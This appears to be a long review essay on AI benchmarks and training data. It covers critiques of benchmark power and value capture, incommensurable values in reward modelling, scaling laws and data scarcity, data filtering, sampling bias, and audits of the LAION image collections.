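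Computer vision abstracts emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues would expect. But abstracts in interdisciplinary fields, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, were more likely than those in traditional fields to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty or efficiency. So computing researchers do not all share the same narrow priorities. However, abstracts leave out a lot, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches and simple classifiers favour values that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that writers usually imply a value without naming it, for instance by writing that they "propose a technique" when they mean that it is new.

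### Who sets the tests

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) examine who has power over evaluation. They argue that a prominent benchmark directs other people's work, because researchers need citations and jobs and so try to raise the scores their field recognises. The companies with the most computing power are best placed to turn the results into products and prestige. Well-funded laboratories also increasingly create the popular benchmarks, so the same organisations can end up designing the tests, competing on them and profiting from the results.

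One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research company Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for it, and neither company disclosed this until after OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking score on the test. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

Language coverage is another example. Collecting and cleaning text costs money, and most popular benchmarks for language models are in English, so companies have a reason not to spend their budgets on text in other languages. Their models then serve speakers of those languages worse, which the published scores don't show. Researchers who work on those languages also get less attention, even if their work is excellent.

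Branford and Kraft analyse these harms using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of five "faces of oppression". They find four of them in benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They call the result a structural injustice because most people involved mean well and break no rules, and they consider it avoidable because some participants have the power to change the system but have not done so. To remedy it, they propose local evaluations designed for specific uses, with affected communities helping to decide what a good result would be.

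They answer two objections. The first is that anyone can publish a benchmark. They reply that few benchmarks become standards, and that a small university group that improves a score rarely has the means to exploit its advance. The second is that frontier research is simply expensive. They reply that the expense looks unavoidable only because the present benchmarks define what counts as an advance.

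A defender of benchmarks can accept much of this criticism, as Hardt does, and still think the alternatives would concentrate power further. An open test helped outsiders such as the Toronto group in 2012, much as fixed rules of calculation helped the outsiders in Porter's history. If AI companies stopped publishing comparable scores, the public would have to rely on the companies' advertising to compare their models.

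The defender can also question whether benchmarks exclude poorer laboratories. Training a large model is very expensive whether or not anybody ranks it, and customers would probably pay for the more capable one anyway. Branford and Kraft don't estimate how much research benchmarks have displaced, and they accept that there is so far no better alternative, which makes the word "avoidable" harder to justify. Their argument is more convincing about changes a company could easily make, such as disclosing who paid for a test or reporting scores for each language.

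## The philosophical criticism: some values are lost when they become numbers

Some philosophers object to metrics even when they are accurate and nobody games them. C. Thi Nguyen, of the University of Utah, thinks that people who adopt an institution's metric as their own value often end up with a value that suits them badly. Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang argue, in different ways, that some choices don't fit on a single scale. Nguyen's argument is independent of theirs, so a good answer to one may not answer the other.

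### How a metric captures a value

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. Their surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified or numerical. That version then dominates their reasoning in the relevant part of life, and they don't tailor it to themselves.

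The third condition excludes a lot of harmless measuring. Suppose a woman wants to feel stronger and less stiff, and aims at 10,000 steps a day because steps are easy to check. If she doesn't feel better after three months, she changes the target. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy, because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. In the law school case, he thinks the schools were mostly responding to incentives. The applicants are a clearer case of capture, since many of them came to want the highest-ranked school simply because it ranked highest.

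Value capture can replace a person's values entirely, as when someone who chose a career for the joy of it comes to care only about the money. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but use a metric to apply them. An academic still says she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each article by its citations and writes the next one to attract them. Asking people what they value won't reveal this kind of capture. A company's engineers could likewise still say they want a helpful chatbot but call a new version better only if its benchmark score rises.

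### The argument from tailoring

Nguyen's main argument about the harm of capture builds on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of practical induction. Millgram thinks people learn which particular aims suit them, such as running a faster marathon, by living with those aims for a while rather than deducing them from a general idea of the good life. On his account, interest and absorption are evidence that an aim suits someone, while boredom and dread are evidence against it. Nguyen learned this way from rock climbing. Trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty made him miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy.

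People who adjust their aims in this way make them fit their temperament and circumstances, and Nguyen argues that they live better as a result. Someone captured by a metric no longer makes these adjustments, and can't change how the metric is calculated, such as how a Fitbit counts steps.

Nguyen doesn't think a better metric would solve the problem, because institutions need figures that strangers can understand and add up. In an example he takes from Porter's history of quantification, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it covered less ground in a fertile valley than in poor country. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all a similar living, but ten acres each would not have. However, only local people could say how big a hide was, while a distant official could check an acre. Nguyen thinks the features that make a measure useful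 to the official make it a poor personal value.

Choosing the metric democratically doesn't remove the difficulty. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen and his colleagues wanted to defend the humanities at their university, and settled on targets for the number of posts and the diversity of the staff. He also wanted a target for creativity, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked it over the years. He calls this problem value swamping.

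Nguyen concedes that capture can be voluntary, as when people buy Fitbits hoping the score will get them moving when their willpower fails. He doesn't claim that capture is always wrong, and he thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating people. An earlier version of the paper argued that capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument because even autonomous people get many of their values from others, and he is undecided whether a better version of it would work.

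His remaining argument is instrumental, since it depends on tailored values making lives go better. That is partly an empirical claim, for which he has little direct evidence. Espeland and Sauder found that rankings changed what applicants wanted, but not that the applicants became unhappier lawyers. Feelings can also mislead, as a medical student bored by anatomy may do well to persevere. The argument is strongest for hobbies, where enjoyment is much of the point, and weaker for measures such as a surgeon's infection rate.

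### *The Score* and its reviewers

In his popular book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores that feel liberating in games feel deadening at work. Rothfeld (2026) explains in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* that a chess player adopts an artificial goal for the length of a game and enjoys the struggle it creates. Institutional metrics have no such limits, and people take them for facts about what is good. Nguyen himself recalls, in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, becoming so obsessed with journal and department rankings that he wrote philosophy that bored him.

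The book does not reject measurement. Nguyen calls step counts a "middling proxy for activity" in LiveNews.co.nz's *Are you ruled by numbers?* (2026), though a day of rock climbing may involve fewer steps than an ordinary day. He told Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) that there is a trade-off between transparency and trust, because figures the public can understand may leave out what experts know.

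Henderson's *Value capture is monocropping for the soul* describes three responses considered in Nguyen's book: building better metrics, giving up on metrics and the central institutions that need them, and "value federalism". Nguyen prefers the last, under which people would pursue some values collectively and others locally or alone, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and leaves others to towns. He rejects the second partly because he has chronic health conditions and depends on large institutions.

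Jared Henderson, a former academic philosopher, is sympathetic but finds some of the claims too vague. One is that metrics create hermeneutical injustice, depriving people of concepts they need to understand their own experience. In *Metrics create hermeneutical injustice*, he asks whether this applies to all metrics, most or only some. He wants "a theory of tethering", an account of what keeps a metric connected to the thing that matters. The objection also applies to the 2024 paper, which defines capture carefully but gives little help in predicting which metrics will capture whom. In *Book Review*, Martin (2026) quotes Nguyen as saying that escaping capture is incredibly hard and that he has no "great answer".

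### Two careers and a pay rise

Even someone who had tailored their values perfectly might be unable to put them on one scale. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) defines incommensurable items as those that "lack a common measure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers mean only that there is no unit for measuring how much better one item is than another, while others mean that nobody can rank the items.

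In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways. They use a tool, respect a stranger and love a child, and these attitudes differ in kind, not just in amount. She criticised economists who infer the value of a life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If workers accept $1,000 a year for an additional one in 10,000 risk of death, these economists value a life at $10 million. But a worker may take the job out of a duty to support a family, which is not the same as putting a price on survival. Economists can answer that a government with a limited budget for crash barriers implicitly puts a price on life through what it spends, whether or not it calculates one.

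Chang thinks two things can be comparable without sharing a unit, and without one being better or the two being exactly equal. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) gives the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose someone has thought hard about both and finds neither better. If the careers were equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. But the person may well still find neither better, which would mean the careers were not equal to begin with.

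In symbols, let *A* be accounting, *A*<sup>+</sup> accounting with the pay rise and *B* skydiving, and let ≻ mean "is better than" and ~ "is equal to". Then

$$A^+ \succ A \quad\text{and}\quad A \sim B \quad\text{imply}\quad A^+ \succ B$$

Someone who accepts that the pay rise is an improvement but rejects the conclusion has to deny that *A* and *B* are equal. Besides better, worse and equal, Chang proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

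This small-improvement argument doesn't show that the careers can be compared at all, so Chang adds a chaining argument. Mozart is clearly a better artist than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the hopeless one to Michelangelo. If a step that small can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics point out that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap no matter how many grains you remove. Chang denies that her argument has this flaw.

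Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the pay-rise case may show only that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. One career may also be better without the person knowing it. Chang responds to this second possibility with an example about taste. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea knows how much she likes each, yet she may find neither better, even if the coffee is made slightly more fragrant. The example makes ignorance a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule out vagueness.

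### The decision theorist's reply

A decision theorist can say that numbers as such distort nothing. Take a finite set of options, and write *x* ≽ *y* for "*x* is at least as good as *y*". Suppose a person's ranking is complete, so that for any two options at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose it is also transitive, so that *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z* imply *x* ≽ *z*. Now give each option a number by counting the options that it is at least as good as, including itself:

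$$u(x) = \left|\{y : x \succeq y\}\right|$$

These numbers reproduce the ranking exactly. If *x* ≽ *y*, then by transitivity *x*'s count includes everything in *y*'s count, so *x*'s number is at least as high. If *x* is not at least as good as *y*, then by completeness *y* is better. *y*'s count then includes everything in *x*'s count and also *y* itself, which *x*'s count does not, so *y* has the higher number.

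If someone ranks dinner with friends above the opera, and the opera above a long walk, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1. They do not imply that dinner is worth three walks, because 30, 2 and 1 would represent the ranking equally well. Even extreme priorities are no obstacle. The philosopher James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, described values of which any amount, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Such a ranking can still be complete and transitive, so over finitely many options the same counting works. (It can fail if the amounts vary continuously.)

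The reply is correct, but it barely weakens Nguyen's argument. He objects to people adopting standards designed for an institution's purposes, whereas the number *u* comes from a person's own ranking. Nobody could collect it without asking her, so it isn't the kind of metric he has in mind.

Against Chang, the reply assumes what she denies, that the ranking is complete. Suppose accounting scores 8 for security and 3 for excitement, and skydiving scores 2 and 9. The average is 5.5 for both. If the pay rise lifts accounting's security to 8.2, its average becomes 5.6 and accounting wins, even though the person is still torn. Economists can avoid this by using several utility functions instead of one:

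$$x \succeq y \iff u_i(x) \ge u_i(y) \text{ for every } i$$

By this rule the better-paid accounting job beats the original one, and neither beats skydiving. So numbers can also represent an incomplete ranking, though a single number for each option cannot. But the model treats the two careers as incomparable, so it doesn't capture Chang's claim that they are comparable and on a par.

The best-known argument for completeness is that people with incomplete rankings can trade themselves into a loss. Someone with the better-paid accounting job might swap it for skydiving, which she considers no worse, and then swap skydiving for the original, lower-paid accounting job, leaving her worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but her choices will then depend on her history as well as her current options. Philosophers disagree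 about whether that is irrational, and so about whether a rational person's ranking has to be complete.

### What raters' choices leave out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values. Preferences show which option someone favours but not why, and a single utility function cannot represent incommensurable values. Expected utility theory also places no moral limits on preferences, so a consistently cruel person can satisfy all its axioms. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

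The problem could arise in training through the formula that turns raters' choices into rewards. Suppose raters split evenly between a frank answer and a gentle one, so the two get equal rewards. A clearer version of the frank answer beats the original 88 per cent of the time, which gives it 2 extra points. The formula then implies that the clearer version will also beat the gentle answer 88 per cent of the time. But if frankness and gentleness are on a par, raters may still split almost evenly between those two. A reward model trained on all three comparisons would then misrepresent at least one of them.

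The problem starts when developers collect the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that raters generally have to pick an answer and can't declare two answers incomparable. Letting them record a tie wouldn't be enough, because a tie means the answers are equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then made up their mind in favour of Lisbon. The record of the choice would look the same in each case. The paper concedes that, with enough good data, an AI system could in principle learn to imitate people's responses to hard choices. That might be enough for a travel assistant, but the system still wouldn't have learned why people chose as they did.

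Chang told Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her view that AI design rests on two mistaken assumptions about human values, and that more data and computing power won't inevitably correct them. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. This requires machines to distinguish a hard choice from one that is merely difficult for them to predict.

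### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022) that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers agree neither on which moral theory is right nor on whether moral claims are true in the way factual claims are. Developers could treat the majority's opinion as correct, but the score would then measure agreement with the majority. Moral dilemmas are especially unsuitable because philosophers invented them to explore intuitions and test theories, and they have no agreed solutions. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values, which raises the question of whose values they are.

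"Impossible" is right for a single score of overall ethical quality, but too strong for narrower tests. Disagreement about hard cases doesn't prove that easy ones have no answer, and a developer can check whether a chatbot helps with fraud without settling what moral truth is. ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 moral examples that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, deliberately leaves out ambiguous dilemmas. A high score on such a test is evidence that a model recognises widely shared judgements, but only weak evidence of how it will handle a dispute over euthanasia.

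### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick" models of value. Their added structure would let an AI system tell a lasting value from a passing wish, take account of people's relationships, and apply a value to new situations. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a condolence letter and accepts the first draft. His preference data would show only that he accepted it. A thick model might include his wish to be honest with a grieving friend, so the assistant could ask him for a memory to put in the letter.

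An earlier project by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), shows one way to collect such information. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. It turned their answers into cards describing what each person would pay attention to when making that choice. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the network would give better advice. The researchers also still relied on numbers, because they had to count judgements to find out which values people considered wiser, though they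 did this later in the process and kept people's reasons attached.

A developer may object that an AI system has to act on some criterion. A chatbot must send one reply or another, and even a refusal is a choice. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that no correct weights exist for values such as liberty and equality. It describes the usual technical answer, in which the system discards any option that another beats outright and accepts that it can't rank the rest. A flat-hunting assistant could drop a flat that is both more expensive and further from work than another, and let its user choose among those left.

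This answer shows that a system can act without a complete ranking, but it helps less as the number of criteria grows. If 100 flats vary independently on two criteria, about 5 will remain on average. With five criteria, about 44 will. The user then needs a shorter list, and any rule for shortening it will favour some criteria over others. Written principles don't avoid the problem either. A developer who trains a model on them usually needs a person or another model to grade how well each answer complies, and training then optimises for those grades.

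## Does more data make a better AI system?

Researchers can test directly whether more text makes a better language model. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and fit a formula to the results. The best-known of these scaling laws comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind:

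$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

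Doubling *D* multiplies the third term by 2<sup>−0.28</sup>, a cut of about 18 per cent, and does not change the other two. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. Another 1.4 trillion tokens would lower its total loss only from 1.94 to 1.91. A developer would need about twelve times as much text to halve the third term.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

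In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on relatively little text. For a computing budget ten times bigger, they recommended a model 5.5 times bigger but only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should both grow by a factor of about 3.2.

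Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and read some losses partway through, before the full reduction. This made short runs look worse than they should have and distorted the estimate of how the best model size changes with the computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues also used many very small models.

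Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Hoffmann and colleagues used about as many operations to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. According to the formula, the two models' losses differ by less than 3 per cent, so a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in correct answers.

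Other qualities did not improve as the loss fell. An automatic scorer rated 25,000 unprompted texts from each model for toxicity, and the average scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference.

The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. In the new fit *β* is 0.37, so doubling the text cuts the data term by 22 per cent. But that term is also smaller than in the old fit, so Chinchilla's total loss would fall by only 0.9 per cent. The advice to developers did not change, because the new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the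 old ones implied about 70.

### Where the next tokens will come from

Developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company also pays for computation every time someone uses the model, so it may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's records of open models, from Hoffmann and colleagues, and from the Chinese company DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the table counts only those active parameters.

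| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 673 |

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal about a ninth of that stock, though some may be repeats or machine-written. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the web grows roughly linearly while training computation grows exponentially. It adds that text is already scarce in languages other than English, and in medicine, mathematics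 and high-quality code.

One way to stretch the supply is to use the same text again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models, with 23 to 361 million parameters, on the same text up to 16 times. Suppose a model reads *U* tokens *R* times and reaches the loss that a model of the same size would reach after reading *U*<sub>eq</sub> new tokens once. A repeated token is then worth this fraction of a new one:

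$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{(R-1)\,U}$$

A second pass over the same text was between 0.87 and 1.02 times as valuable as new text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare, too much repetition left the model with a higher loss than training on the text once.

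Developers can also have a model write new text or rephrase existing web pages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes both as alternatives to repeating data, while *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) warns that synthetic text may not cover everything that real text does. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided this collapse if developers kept the original data and added the synthetic text. This is closer to what companies do.

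Developers have moved spending towards reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using it to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, before training a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that training its V3.2 model after the text-prediction stage had cost more than a tenth as much as that stage. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as text prediction. Reinforcement learning needs less new human writing, but it needs tasks whose answers can be checked reliably.

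### Filtering the web

Hoffmann and colleagues guessed that larger datasets would help only if the data was good. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, argued that careful selection could make error fall faster than the usual scaling curve predicts. Adding data brings diminishing returns partly because most new examples repeat what a model has already learned. In their theory, developers should keep the hard examples if they have plenty of data and the easy ones if they have little. If the examples could be ranked perfectly, error could fall exponentially as the selected set grew.

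Their practical results were more modest. They could discard 20 per cent of ImageNet without losing accuracy, but most ranking methods that had worked on smaller image collections did poorly on ImageNet. Pruning also tended to worsen imbalances between categories.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, tested ways of selecting training text. Its organisers fixed the models and training recipes, and participants competed to choose the best data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The organisers' own filter kept about 1 per cent of the archive. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens drawn mainly from this selection, scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

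Such filters are themselves proxies for quality. The last stage of the DataComp-LM filter favoured pages that resembled examples of good explanations, including popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A page can be valuable without resembling these examples. Leo Gao, who later led the experiments on over-optimised reward models, found in 2021 that filtering text too aggressively made a language model worse, and suggested Goodhart's law as the reason.

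Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when computation is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, often with many passes over the text. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with 330 million or more eventually reached a lower loss on the full sample than on any filtered version.

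Some of the larger models even improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order. A model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected from a shuffled page that contains both words.

This is good evidence that junk does little harm to a model with enough capacity to tell it apart from useful text, but it does not mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat one standard filter only at about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, some 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest runs. They expect false statements in text that otherwise looks reliable to do damage at any scale, though a brief check found few of them in Common Crawl. Their main measure was loss, which would not show whether the model had become ruder or less fair.

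Researchers disagree about whether developers should loosen their data filters as computation grows. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best level of strictness after allowing for random variation between training runs, and suggests that a rival finding of a trend depended on extrapolation.

### When a thousand examples are enough

Small, carefully chosen datasets have sometimes matched much larger ones. Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code, on about 7 billion tokens of filtered web pages, plus textbook-style lessons and exercises written by GPT-3.5. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) reports that phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. StarCoder, with about twelve times the parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6 per cent. In case the exercises resembled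 the test, the researchers removed those most like it and retrained the model, which still beat StarCoder.

An even smaller set was enough to improve mathematical reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with worked solutions, chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained Qwen2.5-32B further on those. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. A version trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16, and one trained on a random 1,000 solved 11. A difference of one problem on a 30-problem test isn't reliable, but the chosen set and the full set also gave similar results on two other tests, which supports the case for selection.

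Qwen2.5-32B had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, before it was given those 1,000 examples. The examples probably taught it to use abilities it already had, such as working through a problem at length, rather than mathematics from scratch.

Factual knowledge is harder to get from a small set. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. One large model answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. A model can't learn who was mayor of a small town in 1950 from mathematical proofs, however good they are, and a strict filter may remove the only page that names the mayor.

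### Why two million answers can be worth 400

Even a very large dataset may not represent the people or things it is supposed to describe. Developers can easily miss this, because the text they hold back to measure the loss often comes from the same sources as the training text and has the same gaps.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for this problem in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). For any sample, the difference between its average and the true average of the population is exactly

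$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero. If people who support a policy are slightly more willing to answer a survey about it, *ρ* is above zero.

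Suppose 2.3 million of 230 million American adults answer a yes-or-no question and *ρ* is 0.005. Meng estimated a *ρ* of about this size for Donald Trump's supporters in a large 2016 election survey, though it was negative because they were less likely to respond. In this example *f* is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and the error is 0.05*σ*. A random sample of *n* people typically has an error of *σ*/√*n*, which is also 0.05*σ* when *n* is about 400, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

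If opinion is evenly split, *σ* is 0.5 and the survey's estimate is off by about 2.5 percentage points. A researcher who treated the answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. Collecting more answers would narrow that margin but correct the estimate only slowly, unless the new answers came from people who had been less willing to respond.

In 2021, Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys of vaccination in the United States with official records. One survey, which recruited people through Facebook, received about 250,000 answers a week. In May it overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers every two weeks overstated it by 14 points. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos received only about 1,000 answers a week but recruited people more carefully,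 and its estimates were reliable.

By Meng's formula, a *ρ* of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error in a sample of 250,000 people. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April the Facebook survey's weekly sample was less accurate than a random sample of ten people. The researchers who ran the survey replied that they had designed it to track changes over time and compare places. A constant bias would cancel out in such comparisons, but the survey's bias grew during the vaccination campaign.

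Meng's formula is about averages, and language models do more than estimate them. But a developer who adds another trillion tokens from the same websites has a similar problem to the Facebook survey, because the extra text still underrepresents people who rarely write on those sites.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and its critics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argued that "size doesn't guarantee diversity" in the data used to train language models. OpenAI had built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors had found that at most 15 per cent were women or girls. People who leave a website because of harassment also contribute less text to it.

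Bender and colleagues warned that filters can make this worse. One common filter deleted every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual or offensive. It could also remove pages where gay and transgender people used some of those words about themselves. The researchers recommended that developers spend money on choosing and documenting data instead of collecting more than anyone could examine.

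The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that many of these objections apply to language models of any size, so they are not arguments against large ones in particular. A small dataset can be just as unrepresentative. He also thought the paper presented political judgements as scientific ones, for instance by assuming that a model should not reflect language as people actually use it.

The title refers to a different claim, that a language model strings words together according to their statistics "without any reference to meaning". Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a version of this claim in 2022. They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could work out from the model's internal activity which squares were occupied and by whom. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's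 predicted moves changed to match. The experiment suggests that predicting sequences can lead a model to represent what the sequences describe. Othello is much simpler than the world, so the experiment doesn't show how far this goes in language. Even a model that represents its subject well can have learned it from an unrepresentative group of writers.

### What the LAION audits found

Hardly anyone outside the large AI companies can examine their training data. LAION, a German non-profit, published its image collections, so researchers could check how they changed as they grew. The first large collection, from 2021, linked to 400 million images with captions taken from the web. The next, from 2022, linked to more than 5 billion.

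Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined the smaller collection in 2021 and found pornography, racist slurs and images of rape. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and other colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on captions from the 400 million images and from a later English collection of 2 billion. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger collection. Such detectors make mistakes, and a modest difference may partly reflect which pages LAION happened to collect. But the result counts against the hope that bad material would be diluted as a collection grew. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that, even at a constant rate, a bigger dataset contains more toxic and private material in total.

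Training on more data increased racial bias in some image models and reduced it in others. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and colleagues had image models match photographs of faces with labels, including "criminal". Larger models trained on 2 billion images were 65 per cent more likely to give that label to Black men than those trained on 400 million, and 69 per cent more likely to give it to Latino men. Among smaller models, the likelihood fell with more data. Developers could not have known which effect to expect without testing for it.

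In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's 5-billion-image collection included links to about a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Defenders of LAION can fairly say that outsiders found these images only because the data was public, and that closed collections may contain the same material.

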